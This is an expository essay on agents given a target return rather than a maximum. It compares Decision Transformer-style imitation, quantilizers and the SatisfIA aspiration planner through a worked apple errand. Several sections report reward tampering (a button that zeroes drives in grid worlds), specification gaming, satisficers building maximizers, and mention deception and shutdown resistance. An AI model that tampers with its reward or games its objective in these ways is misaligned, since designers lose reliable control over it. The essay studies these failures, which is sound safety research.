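# Choosing among policies that reach the same target return: by training data or by a planner's explicit criterion

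## Why a target return does not settle what an agent does

An agent with a target return is a decision-making system told to reach a given amount of some measured quantity, rather than as much of it as possible. In most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, a designer instead writes down a reward and the system looks for the behaviour that collects the most of it. But a written reward rarely captures everything the designer cares about, and a strong maximizer tends to end up in situations where the reward and the designer's aims differ. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that such a system often scores well by taking extreme or nonsensical actions.

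A target removes the push towards extremes. But while usually only one or a few ways of behaving get the most apples, a great many get three. Some of those may be harmful, and the instruction to get three does not specify which one the agent should use.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

The usual formal model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the situation includes the whole history so far, while simpler policies depend only on the current state.

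A trajectory is one complete record of states, actions and rewards from the start of an episode to its end, and the return is the sum of its rewards:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Marklund and colleagues shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference for a short errand. Dima and colleagues use separate terms, calling the sum the Total and each increment a Delta, because they do not assume that more of the quantity is always better.

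A world model represents the environment by predicting how likely each outcome of an action is. With a correct model of a small world, a computer can work backwards from the last step and calculate what every policy will achieve. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a model is usually unavailable, so the system must learn from experience instead.

### An errand for three apples

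An agent must bring home three apples. It can go to the market, which is open with probability 0.9 and sells apples in lots of three or six. If the market is closed, the agent comes home with nothing. Or it can go to the neighbour's orchard, where it always gets three apples but takes them without permission. The return is the number of apples the agent brings home, whether or not it had permission to take them.

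There is also a log of 1,000 earlier trips, in which nobody bought six apples. The traveller went to the market on 950 of them, bringing home three apples 855 times and none 95 times. On the other 50, the traveller went to the orchard and brought back three apples every time.

Two numbers describe a policy here. Let $q$ be the probability of going to the orchard, and $r$ the probability of buying six apples on finding the market open. The expected return, meaning the average over many trips, is

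$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 3q + (1-q)\cdot 0.9\cdot(3+3r).$$

Set this equal to 3 and move $3q$ to the other side:

$$(1-q)(2.7+2.7r) = 3(1-q).$$

As long as $q$ is below 1, the factor $(1-q)$ cancels and $r = 1/9$. An agent that buys three apples every time the market is open averages only 2.7, because of the closed days; buying six on one open day in nine makes up the difference exactly. And $q$ has dropped out altogether. An agent that never enters the orchard meets the target, and so does one that raids it on half of its trips, or on 99 in 100. (At $q=1$ the agent never sees the market, so $r$ can be anything.)

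No calculation based only on the number of apples can distinguish these agents. Marklund and colleagues point out that comparing performance with the best achievable cannot distinguish a harmless shortfall from a detrimental outcome. The errand has the same problem, because the honest shopper and the habitual thief both fall 2.4 apples short of the best possible average of 5.4. The two agents differ in whether they satisfy a preference that the designer holds but has not written into the reward.

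### How many policies succeed

Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, uses a geometric argument to show how large the set of policies that meet a target is. Treat every policy as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, one for each probability that a policy can set freely. Requiring a fixed expected total imposes one equation, which typically removes one dimension, so the policies that meet the target form a set of dimension $d-1$. If the target is an interval instead, small changes to a policy inside the set usually keep it inside, so the set has the full dimension $d$. Maximizing the expected total typically leaves a single policy, or a few more or less equivalent ones.

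For the errand $d$ is 2, and the policies fill a square with $q$ along one side and $r$ along the other.

| Goal | Successful policies | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| As many apples as possible on average | $q=0$, $r=1$ | one point |
| Exactly 3 on average | the line $r=1/9$ and the edge $q=1$ | lines, with no area |
| Between 2.9 and 3.1 on average | a band around those lines | about 23% |
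| At least 3 on average | everything with $r \ge 1/9$, and the edge $q=1$ | 8/9 |

The feasibility interval, the range of expected totals that some policy can attain, runs here from 2.7 to 5.4. The word "typically" is needed because a target of 5.4 requires maximization, which shrinks the set back to one point. A target of "at least 3" has a different weakness, since the full maximizer also meets it.

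An agent that need not maximize can use the extra freedom to act more conservatively, which Dima and colleagues see as an opportunity. But the dimension count doesn't show whether the added policies are good. In the band from 2.9 to 3.1, about 78% of the area belongs to policies that choose the orchard more often than not. The orchard yields three apples for certain, so an agent that nearly always goes there can do almost anything on its rare market days and still average close to three. The percentage assumes that area is measured evenly in $q$ and $r$, and another measure would give a different figure. Still, a designer who widened the interval and then picked a successful policy at random would usually get one that steals from the orchard more often than not.

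### Armstrong's objection

The older name for an agent that accepts a "good enough" outcome is a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong made the standard complaint about satisficers in a short March 2015 post, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" (listed on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page). He had argued four years earlier that satisficers want to become maximizers, but he now said it was a bigger problem that nobody had specified what a satisficer does.

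Armstrong's example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It might just press the button. It might equally rewrite itself into a maximizer first, since a maximizer would press the button too, or release a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All three options meet the threshold. Armstrong observed that the definition of a satisficer does not require it to do the minimum, although people picture it that way, so anyone who wants that behavior has to add it.

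One can argue that real satisficers are maximizers whose utility function also counts time and effort. A person who stops at the first decent restaurant, for example, saves herself a walk. This makes the behaviour definite, but only because someone has specified how much the effort of walking counts, which is the deliberate addition that Armstrong asked for. Any actual program also makes a definite choice, because it searches in some order and stops somewhere, but that choice then depends on details of the search that nobody selected for safety.

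So a target needs a second rule, and the two main candidates are the distribution of the training data and an explicit secondary criterion. A return-conditioned model learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action given the situation and the return that followed, so its choice depends on how often different trajectories occur in the data. An aspiration-based planner uses its world model to find the options compatible with the target, then chooses among them by a stated measure such as variance or impact. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, describes Decision Transformer, a well-known return-conditioned model, as the closest existing design to its own. The project works on planning to complement this learning approach. The project also aims to keep the world model separate from the decision algorithm, which would be written by hand, and this rules out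 a single neural network that does both jobs.

### Reaching a return once and reaching it on average

The two designs also differ over what it means to reach three apples. A realised return is what one episode brings in. An expected return is the average over all the episodes that a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. In a world without chance the two coincide. At the market they do not:

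- An agent that always goes to the market and always buys three comes home with exactly three apples on 90% of its trips. Its expected return is 2.7.
- An agent that always goes to the market and buys six with probability 1/9 comes home with exactly three on 80% of its trips, with six on 10% and with none on 10%. Its expected return is 3.

Someone who wants three apples tonight should prefer the first agent, but someone stocking a pantry over a year might prefer the second. Only the second agent meets the target by the planner's criterion.

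A return-conditioned model learns from realised returns. According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), the number attached to each step during training is the reward that the recorded episode went on to collect. In use, a person supplies the number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the routine as stating a target, taking the predicted action, subtracting the reward just received from the target, and repeating. This routine does not average over possible outcomes.

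The difference can be expensive. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling problem with three actions, one of which always pays 1 while the other two are gambles. In their data, a third of the trajectories that ended with a reward of 1 got there through a lucky gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time. That gamble is worth −2.5 on average, so the model's expected return is

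$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17.$$

More data does not help, because unlucky gambles have a different return and so never appear among the examples with a return of 1. Paster and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited data, such a model reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode achieved it gives no information about the random outcomes during that episode.

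*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between the criterion for marking an episode as a success and the objective on which people later judge the policy. That seems to be the right diagnosis for the errand too. The criterion "came home with three apples" includes 855 market trips and leaves out the 95 wasted ones, although the same habit produced both. Across all 950 trips, that habit averaged 2.7 apples.

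Dima and colleagues describe the goal of decision transformers as making the *expected* return equal the target. This is a reasonable account of what a user hopes for, but it describes what the model learned only where chance plays little part. Even the weaker link between the requested return and the realised one can fail, since *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* cites experiments in which models made poor use of the requested return.

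### A test of whether a bounded goal prevents tampering

The bad policies described so far get real apples in a bad way, but an agent might also interfere with the counting. A modest goal seems like it should help by itself, because an agent should gain little from gaming a measure with a fixed maximum. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a reward modelled on biological needs.

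The agents lived in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In the other, KeyCorridor, it unlocks a door to fetch a ball. Besides the reward for solving the task, each agent had three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open things), which grew over time and which the matching activity relieved. Metoyer defined the drive $D$ as the sum of the squared needs and paid the agent for every reduction in it. Added up over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments telescope:

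$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0.$$

Each need starts at 0.5, so $D_0$ is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and an agent can earn at most that from the needs. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action, a button that sets all three needs to zero.

Agents trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it, on the same random seeds. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Metoyer had predicted 6 successes with the button. The DoorKey agents with the button picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and their behaviour stayed close to random.

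DoorKey agents with the button ended up with satisfaction scores of 0.71–0.74 per episode from their needs. Agents without the button scored 0.56–0.74 in the settings where every run solved the task. Anyone who looked only at this bounded signal could not have told the two groups apart, or would have thought the agents that failed the task were doing slightly better.

An agent that perfectly maximized the total reward would have avoided this failure by tampering a little and still finishing the task. An agent that leaves the task unsolved can collect at most 0.75 in total, while Metoyer found routes in the same worlds that solved the task and returned at least 1.46, typically by pressing the button once or twice on the way. It is unclear why PPO did not learn to do this. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode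 and so collects nearly the whole bounded reward without learning anything, while the rare reward for reaching the goal has too little effect on training.

The bound removed the incentive to abandon the task but did not stop a learner from doing so. PPO was still maximizing a sum of rewards and had no target return, so the experiment does not show that a return-conditioned model or an aspiration-based planner would fail in the same way. The experiment also covers only two small tasks and essentially one configuration of one algorithm, and Metoyer made the comparison with the best routes after seeing the results.

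Penalizing button presses did get agents to solve the task again. In one DoorKey configuration, they solved it in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted 3 of 20 at the 0.1 penalty.

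## The case for letting the training data choose

The travellers in the log went to the market on 950 of their 1,000 trips, presumably because most of them knew they shouldn't take a neighbour's apples. A model that imitates the trips that brought home three apples will mostly go to the market too, even though its reward counts only apples. Supporters of the data rule argue from cases like this that recorded human behaviour reflects many concerns a designer would forget to write into a reward, so a model that imitates the successful behaviour should pick up those concerns along with the skill.

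### How a Decision Transformer works

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats controlling an agent as a prediction problem. Its model is built on GPT, a neural network architecture used in many language models. It predicts the next action from the situations, actions and returns before it, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it.

The data need some preparation. For every step $t$ of a recorded trajectory, Chen and colleagues compute the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

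$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Chen and colleagues wrote each trajectory as a sequence of triples of return-to-go, state and action. They used returns-to-go rather than plain rewards because they wanted the model to choose actions based on future rewards.

If apples count at the moment the traveller buys or picks them, the log of the errand looks like this:

| Trips | First label, situation and action | Second label, situation and action |
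|---|---|---|
| 855 | 3, at home, go to the market | 3, market open, buy three |
| 95 | 0, at home, go to the market | 0, market closed, go home |
| 50 | 3, at home, go to the orchard | 3, in the orchard, pick three |

The 95 wasted trips carry the label 0 from the first step, before the traveller could have known that the market was closed.

Training is ordinary supervised learning. The network receives a stretch of the sequence and predicts each action from everything before it, including the label and situation immediately before the action, while a mask hides everything later. An optimizer adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error. Unlike most reinforcement learning methods, this one doesn't require the network to estimate what an action is worth.

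When the agent runs, a person supplies the first label, and the program subtracts each reward from it. Once the agent has bought three apples, the label is 0 and the errand is over.

The arguments below assume a model that reproduces the frequencies of actions in its training data. Whether a model does this depends on how its error is measured in training. When the actions come from a fixed list, Chen and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. A well-trained model of this kind therefore goes to the orchard as often as travellers with the same label did. For continuous actions such as steering angles, they use squared error, which is lowest at the average action. If half the drivers in the data pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average steers into the tree.

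Chen and colleagues usually asked for high returns because they wanted high scores. In a small example, they trained a model on random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. When they asked for the highest possible return at each node, the model produced the shortest path, even though its training data included no expert demonstrations. The same mechanism applies to a modest target such as three apples.

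### Which actions the data favour

Let $p$ stand for frequencies in the log. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action $a$ in a situation $s$, given that the trip went on to bring the target return $R$:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\; p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the choice depends on how often the travellers took each action in that situation and how often the target return followed. Permission, danger and good manners can affect the choice only by having affected how often the travellers took each action.

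In the errand, 905 trips brought home exactly three apples, 50 of them from the orchard:

$$p(\text{orchard} \mid 3) = \frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.905} = 0.0552, \qquad p(\text{market} \mid 3) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.9}{0.905} = 0.9448$$

The model steals on 5.52% of its trips, compared with 5% in the log. Theft rises slightly because stealing from the orchard always works, while the market is closed one day in ten. This is still far better than picking at random among the policies that average close to three apples, since most of those steal on more than half their trips.

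The model brings home

$$0.0552 \times 3 + 0.9448 \times 2.7 \approx 2.72$$

apples on average, and the travellers in the log averaged 2.715. Asking for three apples has changed almost nothing, and the tiny gain comes entirely from extra theft. No other source of improvement exists in this log, because nobody in it bought six apples. Without any purchases of six, the average is 2.7 plus 0.3 times the share of trips to the orchard, so it reaches 3 only if the agent steals every time. The honest way to average three is therefore closed to a model that reproduces the log.

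The model misses its target under the planner's criterion, but it does rather well under the criterion it was trained on. It collects exactly three apples on 90.6% of its trips, while the agent that does average three collects exactly three on only 80%.

### A bound on costs that nobody wrote down

The errand example came out well partly because its numbers were favorable. A more general argument shows how much worse a policy that imitates the filtered log can do than the log itself. From here on, $q$ is the fraction of the log that passes the filter, as is usual in this literature, and no longer the probability of going to the orchard.

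Let $E$ be the event that a recorded trip met the target, with probability $q$, and let $c$ be any cost that is never negative. The average cost over the whole log splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = q\,\mathbb{E}[c \mid E] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{not } E] \;\ge\; q\,\mathbb{E}[c \mid E]$$

Dividing by $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid E] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{q}.$$

So the average cost of the successful trips is at most $1/q$ times the average cost of all trips. With a cost of 1 for every theft, the log averages 0.05, and the bound for trips with three apples is $0.05/0.905 = 0.0552$. The model's rate equals this bound because every theft succeeded, so the filter removed none of them.

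The proof doesn't depend on what $c$ measures, so it covers theft, trampled flower beds and any other harm that the designer never thought of, whereas an explicit criterion can guard only against harms that somebody has described. Nobody has to write the cost down or even be able to recognize it. The designer needs only some reason to believe that the average cost of the recorded behaviour is low enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by $1/q$.

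### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this bound. Her quantilizer, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to the base distribution's actions. On average, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

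Taylor also showed, in a September 2015 post listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, that no other rule does better under the same restriction. Suppose a rule must respect the bound for every possible cost. The cost could fall entirely on any single action $a$, so the rule may choose each action with a probability of at most $p(a)/q$. The best rule under this limit is a quantilizer, which gives the highest-ranked actions their full allowance until the probabilities add up to 1.

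Quantilizing answers much of Armstrong's complaint that a satisficer might just as well create a maximizer. If people who want a paperclip create a maximizer once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of those attempts does so at most once in 100,000. MIRI's argument about delegation is that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

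The bound still permits a lot of harm when the filter is strict. In the errand, the orchard has the highest expected yield, 3 apples against 2.7 for the market. The top 10% of the log by expected apples is therefore all 50 orchard trips and 50 market trips, so a quantilizer that draws from it steals half the time, and one that draws from the top 5% always steals. Both theft rates are exactly the maximum that the $1/q$ bound allows. At $q = 0.905$ the quantilizer steals on 5.52% of its trips and goes to the market on the rest, just like the return-conditioned model with a target of three apples.

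The two designs match in this log but need not match in others, because they filter by different things. A quantilizer ranks actions by their *expected* result, which requires some way to predict results. A return-conditioned model filters by what actually happened, including luck, as in the gambling problem of Paster and colleagues. The bound still limits how much a gambler's luck can increase the hidden harm from a single decision, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of apples.

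### Filtering and imitation in experiments

To test whether a trained network behaves like a filtered copy of its data, Chen and colleagues built such a copy for comparison. They trained networks to imitate only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data by episode return, and compared them with a Decision Transformer trained on all of it. On eight datasets from simulated robot tasks, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, imitation of the top 10% averaged 56.7, and imitation of all the data averaged 39.5. With plenty of data, conditioning on a high return performed about as well as discarding the worse data.

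The resemblance broke down when data was scarce. Chen and colleagues used 1% of a large record of play on the Atari game Breakout, with scores scaled so that 100 is the level of a professional player. Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while imitating the top 10% of the data scored 28.5 and imitating all of it scored 138.9. The model had evidently also learned something from the poor trajectories. That is good for performance but a concern for the cost bound, because a network that generalizes from the whole record may do things that no successful trajectory contains.

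In their 2021 experiments, Chen and colleagues also varied the return they requested. The model's actual return rose with the requested return in every task, and the two matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and two of the robot tasks. In the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a higher return than any in the training data sometimes worked too. However, later experiments have found models that respond poorly to the requested return.

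Unlike the work above, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) measured harm. It used three small tasks, each with one reward that the agent could see and another that expressed what the designer wanted. In a simulated pinball game, the visible reward was the score, but the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to collect points indefinitely. In the other two tasks, the visible rewards were how far to the right a car stood and how far a hopping robot leaned forward. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the visible reward, trained networks to imitate the top fraction, and compared these networks with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning.

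The reinforcement learners gamed the visible reward in all three tasks and scored poorly on the designer's reward. The quantilizers beat them in every task. Their results against plain imitation were much weaker. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks.

Pinball was also the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee assumes access to the true base distribution, whereas the networks learned an approximation from a sample. Having so little data may also have worsened the results, since the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games. So the experiments support imitation over maximizing a flawed reward, but they only slightly support adding the filter.

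### Norms that the reward leaves out

The cost bound is silent about why human behaviour should have low hidden costs to begin with. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, gave an informal argument for this in 2022, in a discussion of agents made from generative models. (A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Decision Transformer is one, with trajectories for examples.)

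Marks draws an analogy to generating pictures of cats. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers and ears, while asking a generative model for a cat produces an ordinary cat. He suggests that the same may hold for agents, with optimization for a written objective producing a strange world that scores well, when people want a normal-looking world that also scores well.

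His main argument is that a model trained on demonstrations tends to follow the demonstrators' norms. Suppose the demonstrators never knock over a vase, because they know that others dislike broken vases. A model trained on their records is then unlikely to knock one over, whatever its objective, because doing so would be unlike anything in the data. The same reasoning applies to tampering with a reward, provided the demonstrators did not tamper. In Metoyer's grid worlds, a model that imitated people who ignored the button would probably not have pressed it.

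The errand shows a limit of this argument. The vase-owners in Marks's example never break the norm, but the travellers stole on one trip in twenty, and the model learns their stealing as accurately as their honesty. A model trained on demonstrations learns the norms that people follow in practice, and follows them about as often as those people do.

Marks also argues that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by exploring, may have to break some vases before it learns that its actions break them. A generative model trains on existing records without acting, so it can't do damage while learning. He grants that any method that learns from a fixed dataset has this advantage. A planner whose world model comes from the same records would therefore share it.

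Marks's last argument is that such agents should show fewer novel behaviours, including deception and resistance to shutdown but also useful inventions. This limits their ability to near the level of the best people in the data. Marks considered raising that limit by training the model further on its own output, which would reintroduce novel behaviour and could eventually make broken vases look normal.

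Marks described his arguments as something between sketches and attempts to justify an intuition, and he listed several ways they could fail. Unfamiliar inputs might produce unfamiliar behaviour, although he was mildly reassured that image generators returned normal-looking pictures for gibberish prompts. The network might represent human behaviour in an odd way, such as planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world, so that a small error would mean planning four steps ahead. A deceptive policy might also differ very little statistically from an honest one, in which case staying close to the data would offer little protection.

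He also leaves open whether training could produce a model with its own goals that imitates people only while doing so serves those goals. The approach also requires a task that people can demonstrate safely, even if badly, such as tending a kitchen. This requirement may rule out managing a smart power grid.

### A fixed return or a percentile

"Condition on a good return" can mean two things, and Marks keeps them apart. The designer can name a return, such as three apples, and keep asking for it. Marks compares this to a satisficer. Or the designer can name a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th, and ask for whatever return that is. Marks prefers this version and regards it as a quantilizer. (He is more nervous about a third option, which favours each trajectory by the exponential of its reward and is equivalent to reward training with a penalty on KL divergence from the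 data.)

The 95th percentile in the errand log is three apples, so the two instructions set the same target. If the agent keeps learning from new trips and some of these bring six apples, the first instruction's target stays at three, while the second's may rise to six.

Asking for a fixed return and asking for a top percentile also differ in what the designer knows in advance. A designer who fixes the return knows what the agent is aiming at but has to find $q$ from the data, and if the return is rare, $1/q$ may be enormous. Accepting anything in the top 5% sets $q$ to 0.05, so the designer knows beforehand that average costs can grow at most twentyfold. This bound requires asking for returns *at or above* the 95th percentile, because the exact return at that percentile could be much rarer than one in twenty. The percentile seems the better choice for someone mainly worried about hidden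 harm, but someone who needs three apples and has no use for six should fix the return.

A stricter filter helps less than one might expect. Keeping the best of 100 samples requires drawing all 100 from the model but supplies only about 6.6 bits of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this criticism and concludes that larger models with longer training would probably outcompete quantilizers. The post adds that a quantilizer built on a generative model can lose its formal guarantee relative to normal human actions, because it may instead sample from the actions of very capable agents, some of them deceptive.

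A reply to the post objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that are not generative models, in cases where the data are safe and a light filter is enough. They were never meant to make generative models safer. That defence seems fair, but it implies that most of the safety has to come from the data.

### What the rule requires of the data

The base behaviour has to be acceptable on average, but the cost bound assumed that cost is never negative. Real behaviour also has hidden benefits, which count as negative costs. These can offset hidden harms in the log's average without offsetting them in the agent's behaviour.

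Suppose every traveller visits a relative on the way to the market, which is worth 1 to the designer, and every theft is worth −19. The hidden value of the log averages $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 19 = 0$, so the behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer that draws from the top 5% always steals, so its hidden value is −19 on every trip. The model told to get three apples does much better, with a hidden value of about −0.10.

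Carey's version of the guarantee accounts for this. Let $I$ be the hidden value of an action, let it average at least $-k$ in the demonstrations, and let it never exceed $b$. Then $b - I$ is a cost that is never negative, and the $1/q$ bound applies to it. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{filtered}}[I] \;\ge\; -\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With $k = 0$ and $b = 1$, this gives the −19 and the −0.10 above. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Carey proves that when hidden value is unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. MIRI also lists ordinary actions with very high or very low expected utility among the cases where quantilizers behave badly.

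The data also have to cover the target. The log has no examples of six apples, so Bayes' rule divides by zero. A network would still output some action, and it might be the right one, as in Seaquest, but the frequencies in the log would no longer limit what it does. A rare target causes a weaker form of the same problem. If only thieves reached it, the surviving share $q$ equals the share of theft, the bound on theft rises to 100%, and the model steals every time.

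Coverage also matters at every step. The $1/q$ bound applies to a single decision, or to a sequence of decisions chosen together in a world without chance. When decisions are made separately, their factors of $1/q$ can multiply. For example, suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely in the base distribution, and harm occurs only if both exceed 0.875. Harm is 64 times as likely as in the base distribution if the agent draws each number separately from the top 12.5%, but 8 times as likely if it draws the pair together from the top 12.5% of pairs, ranked by their sum.

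Bad luck can have a similar effect within one errand. Suppose one of the 95 travellers who found the market closed had walked on to the orchard and picked three apples there. The log then contains 51 thefts and 906 trips with three apples, and the bound puts theft at no more than 5.6%. But a model told to get three apples will sometimes find the market closed when it still needs all three. The log's only example of that situation is a theft, so the model steals whenever the market is closed, and its overall rate of theft rises to about 15%.

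## The case for letting a planner choose by a stated criterion

Unlike a model that copies the errand's log, a planner can choose to buy six apples even if the log contains no example of it. It can use the chance that the market is open and the sizes of the lots, both of which are in its world model, to calculate the honest plan of buying six on one open day in nine. But the world model gives it no reason to prefer the market to the orchard, so a designer has to state that reason as a criterion. Other people can then read, dispute and change the criterion before the agent runs.

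### The position of the SatisfIA project

The aspiration-based planner comes from SatisfIA, the project that Heitzig leads. Its researchers doubt that anyone can write down an objective that a powerful system could safely maximize. People have never agreed on what is good, and even a correct answer might be too complicated to compute or to check against the system's behaviour.

The project's first working hypothesis is that no agent should maximize any function of the state or history of the world. Instead, the user asks for a range. The project's example is a climate management system asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. The agent might still optimize a property of its own policy, such as by making its choices as random as the task allows.

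The second hypothesis is the reason to write the decision algorithm by hand. If training shaped the part of the agent that makes the choices, a tendency to maximize could emerge as a by-product. People can check a written algorithm and sometimes prove things about it. The agent can still learn its world model from data.

Third, the SatisfIA researchers suppose that some safety criteria help almost regardless of what people value. These may include how random the agent's decisions are, how much it changes its surroundings, how novel its behaviour is and how drastically it could alter the world. They compare these criteria very roughly to caution, modesty and patience. They hope that an agent can avoid much of what is dangerous without knowing people's norms, whereas Marks hoped that a model would absorb those norms from people's records.

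The researchers ask readers to assume these hypotheses and don't claim to have shown them. They say that avoiding maximization may be necessary for safety, but they don't present it as a complete plan.

### A guarantee that permits an ice age

Meeting a target on average is easy, and Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, begin with a way of doing it that nobody should use. Let $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ be the lower and upper ends of the feasibility interval at the start, and let the target $E$ lie between them. The agent calculates how far along this interval the target lies:

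$$p=\frac{E-\underline V}{\overline V-\underline V}$$

The planner maximizes return for the whole episode with probability $p$ and minimizes it for the whole episode otherwise. Its expected return is therefore $p\overline V+(1-p)\underline V=E$, as requested.

Suppose this agent is asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, with success measured by the global mean temperature. As Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out, it might toss a weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The average temperature over many tosses would match the target, but either outcome would be a catastrophe. Tossing a coin at every step would make an extreme total less likely, but the agent would take an extreme action each time, and its behaviour would probably be harder to predict.

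In the errand, the same method is harmless only by luck. The highest average, 5.4, and the lowest, 2.7, both come from the market, so the agent never enters the orchard, but nothing in the method depends on how the extreme policies affect anyone else. An agent can meet its target exactly and be as dangerous as a maximizer, so the design's safety has to come from how the agent chooses among the ways of meeting the target.

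### From a target to an action

The algorithm that Heitzig, Dima and Fischer propose uses intermediate actions where it can. They call the target an aspiration, and the agent updates it during the episode. The current aspiration is the expected return that the agent is still meant to collect.

Before acting, the agent works backwards from the last step and calculates the feasibility interval of every state $s$ and every action $a$. The upper ends follow from

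$$\overline V(s)=\max_a \overline Q(s,a),\qquad \overline Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\delta(s,a,s')+\overline V(s')\bigr],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, $\delta$ is the expected change in the measured quantity on the way there, and $\overline V$ is zero once the episode is over. The lower ends, $\underline V$ and $\underline Q$, follow from the same equations with a minimum in place of the maximum. This requires a finite world model in which no state can occur twice, which a step counter in the state ensures.

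In a state with aspiration $E(s)$, the agent then does the following.

1. It gives every action an aspiration $E(s,a)$, which is the point in that action's interval closest to $E(s)$. The authors call this clipping.
2. It picks an under-achieving action $a^-$, whose aspiration is at most $E(s)$, and an over-achieving action $a^+$, whose aspiration is at least $E(s)$.
3. It takes $a^+$ with the following probability, and $a^-$ otherwise:

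$$p=\frac{E(s)-E(s,a^-)}{E(s,a^+)-E(s,a^-)}$$

4. It observes the new state $s'$ and rescales. If the chosen action's aspiration lay a fraction $\lambda$ of the way up that action's interval, the new aspiration lies the same fraction of the way up the interval of the new state:

$$E(s')=\underline V(s')+\lambda\,\bigl[\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\bigr]$$

When both candidates have the same aspiration, any $p$ will do, and the authors use one half.

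The paper's own example also involves apples but differs from the errand here. The agent can stay at home, walk to a market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration after clipping 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
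| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. The mixing probability is $(2.5-0)/(3-0)=5/6$, so it walks on five days in six. On those days it arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack, so it averages $5/6\times 3=2.5$ apples overall.

If it instead picks public transport as the over-achieving action, that action's aspiration already equals 2.5, so $p$ is 1 and the agent takes it for certain. The aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the agent reaches the market, where it can get 3 to 6 apples, it aims for 3.75 and buys the second pack with probability 1/4. If it misses the market, its aspiration drops to zero. The average is $2/3\times 3.75$, which is again 2.5.

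The walking plan shows a drawback of clipping. When the current aspiration lies outside an action's interval, the agent ends up at one end of that interval and behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. Here the only consequence is that it buys the smaller amount, but in a more dangerous world the consequences might be much worse. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest calculating the intervals from two more moderate reference policies instead of the most extreme ones.

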